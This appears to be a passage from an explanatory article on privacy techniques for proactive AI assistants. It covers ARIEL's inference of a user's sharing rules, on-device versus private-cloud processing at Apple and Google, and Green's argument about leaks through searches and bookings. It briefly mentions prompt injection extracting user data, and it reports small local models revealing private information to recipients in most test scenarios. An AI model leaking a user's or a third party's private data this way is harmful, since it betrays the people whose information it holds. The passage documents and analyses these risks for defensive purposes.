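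An assistant that did this for the user on the stalled train might tell Sam that the user was stuck at the office. Sam would have no reason to ask more, but might reasonably stop trusting the user's messages after learning that this was false. "I'll be there around 7:25" gives Sam enough to decide whether to order, and the user can answer any further questions personally.

### Learning a user's own rules

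All these checks rely on some idea of what is appropriate to share, and people disagree about that. In *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2026), Flemings, Yi and colleagues tested whether general norms could predict what particular people would allow. They used existing surveys in which people had judged examples of data sharing involving smart-home assistants or student records. For each of 802 people, they treated 60 judgements as past decisions and had models predict ten more from the same person.

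They also built a system called ARIEL that infers whether a user would share data from the user's past decisions. If a user has let a bank see their full social security number to open an account, ARIEL infers that the bank may see part of the number for the same purpose. Similarly, someone who wouldn't share part of the number presumably wouldn't share all of it. A language model ranks types of data by sensitivity and recipients by trust, and fixed rules compare the new request with past ones that differ in only one respect. If these comparisons give no answer, or support sharing and refusing equally, ARIEL asks the user.

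The table shows how well GPT-5 recognised requests that the user would approve. Wrong approvals and missed approvals both lower the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100.

| What GPT-5 used | Smart home | Student records |
|---|---|---|
| Its own sense of privacy norms | 27.1 | 62.9 |
| General norms taken from the surveys | 58.4 | 51.2 |
| The user's 60 past decisions | 79.0 | 74.0 |
| ARIEL, on the requests it decided | 87.4 | 84.8 |
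| The 60 past decisions, on those same requests | 85.7 | 82.0 |

Past decisions were far better than general norms. ARIEL seems to improve on them considerably, but its score excludes the 24% of smart-home requests and 47% of student-record requests that it handed back to the user. On the requests ARIEL did decide, giving GPT-5 the past decisions worked nearly as well, so most of ARIEL's apparent gain came from recognising which requests were hard. That is useful because an assistant should ask the user about hard requests, but handing back up to half of all requests could soon tire the user.

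Flemings and colleagues point out that ARIEL's reasoning is easy to inspect because ARIEL can cite the past decision behind each answer. But some people made contradictory decisions, and others' views may change over time. The method also creates a sensitive record, because a list of what someone refuses to share, and with whom, indicates what they want to hide. ARIEL also protects Sam only as far as the user's own choices do.

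### Processing in private

The most direct way to keep data from a provider is to run the model on the user's own device, but the model then has to be small. In the PARE tests, three models small enough for a phone succeeded in 3% to 18.5% of runs, compared with 42% for the best large models.

Small models seem to be better at noticing what a user needs than at doing it. The best of the three small models had 64% of its proposals accepted, not far below GPT-5's 70%, but it often failed to carry them out. Yang and colleagues found that a larger model improved ProAgent's use of tools more than its judgement of when to help. A small model on the phone could therefore do the constant watching, and the phone could call a large remote model only after the user accepts a proposal. Most of what the phone observed would never leave it. Nathani and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

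However, a local model that sends nothing to a provider may be more likely to reveal private information to other people. In the PrivacyAlign tests, the small untrained models leaked private information in more than half of the scenarios, compared with 23.3% for GPT-5.5. Using a small local model instead of a large remote one for the message to Sam might hide Northfield from the provider but reveal it to Sam.

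Apple's Private Cloud Compute is meant to let the phone use a large model without letting the company read the data. Apple's 2024 description of the original system sets out roughly these steps:

1. The phone decides that a request is too hard for its own model and gathers the data the request needs.
2. It checks that the available servers are running software listed in a public log, and encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.
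3. The request passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
4. A server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.
5. The server deletes the data. Apple's staff have no remote way to log in and look at it.

Outside researchers can inspect the published software and compare it with the log. Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025 for some features of its Pixel phones. The phone verifies a sealed environment in Google's data centres, sends it encrypted data through relays that hide the phone's address, and gets the result back. Google says even its own engineers cannot see the data. Google's Personal Intelligence evidently works differently, since Google trains on its prompts and responses.

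Neither company has published a comparison of accuracy with and without this protection. There is no obvious reason to expect a large loss, because the servers can run large models. Users must still trust the hardware and the software on the phone. Sullivan cites a June 2026 report that some of the new Siri's processing might run on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. He wrote that until outsiders could inspect that arrangement too, users would largely have to take Apple's word for its security.

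If the system works as described, it's a substantial gain for the user and for Sam, because nothing is kept on the server and there are no old conversations to give the police.

### When the assistant searches, books and writes

The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in June 2026 that this protection covers only a small part of what an assistant does. He accepts that private processing is probably good enough to keep Apple and Google from reading the data on their servers. But an assistant arranging a business dinner also has to search for a restaurant, book it and write to the guests. The easiest way to search may be to send a powerful outside model everything it knows about the guests, including private details that have nothing to do with food, and the secure server would not prevent this even if it worked perfectly.

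Green is partly concerned about incentives, because a search company that also designs the assistant could learn a lot from such queries without opening the user's messages. He also points out that prompt injection could extract data from the assistant, and that a government could require the assistant to report suspected crimes. Cryptography can't prevent either, because the assistant has legitimate access to the data.

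Apple's disclosures about Siri support part of this argument. According to Sullivan, Siri's System Orchestrator coordinates an index of the user's content, what is on the screen, and tools that act inside apps. In Apple's watch-party demonstration, Siri had private data, text from outsiders and a way to send information out, the combination that Green and Sullivan both warn about. Apple's assurances about its servers don't cover what Siri writes in an invitation.

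But the design may limit the leak that Green describes. If Siri books a table through a restaurant app, it may need to share only the date, time and number of guests, which would reveal much less than a free-form question to another company's model. The invitation in the demonstration was also a draft, so the user could have read it before it went out. Users rarely see the assistant's searches, so they usually can't check those in the same way. If Siri searched for a restaurant with good alcohol-free drinks because Sam has stopped drinking, the search service would learn something about the user's evening, though not necessarily Sam's name.

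In the experiment by Duan and colleagues, the records of four errands improved guesses about an invented user by 15 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of how much such requests reveal. That is a real leak, but much smaller than giving someone the user's mailbox. Green is therefore right that private processing can't make an assistant private by itself, but it still keeps data from the party that could learn the most. A check on outgoing messages could reduce the remaining exposure if it also covered searches and bookings. The check would need to run on the phone or the private server, because otherwise whoever ran it would see the data.

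The table lists the techniques in the order that data reaches them. Their drawbacks were measured in different tests, so the results aren't comparable.

| Technique | Exposure removed | Measured cost in accuracy | Exposure left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning on the camera only when needed | Most pictures taken while the wearer is still | None against rival systems; unclear against constant filming | Constant location, transcribed speech, pictures in busy places |
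| Observing app actions, not screens | Anything that merely happens to be on the screen | Not measured | Full notifications and whatever the assistant opens |
| Filtering prompts on the device | Some facts that the remote provider would otherwise see | 13% of answers worse in the more useful setting | 40.5% of sensitive statements in the more private setting |
| Checking messages before sending | Many improper disclosures to recipients | No completion rates for PrivacyChecker; a simpler privacy instruction raised omissions for some models and lowered them for others | 7% to 17% of cases still leaked in live tests; the provider may see everything |
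| Omitting private facts from replies | About 45% of what a recipient could infer | Usefulness down 13% | Clues in the request itself and in answers to follow-up questions |
| Following the user's past decisions | Disclosures that this user would refuse | 24% to 47% of requests handed back to the user | Wrong guesses, and a record of what the user hides |
| Running the model on the device | Everything the model's provider would see | At best 18.5% success, against 42% for large models | Whatever the assistant sends out, which may include more leaks |
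| Processing on private servers | The provider's access to requests and answers | None published | Searches, bookings and messages; trust in the hardware and software |
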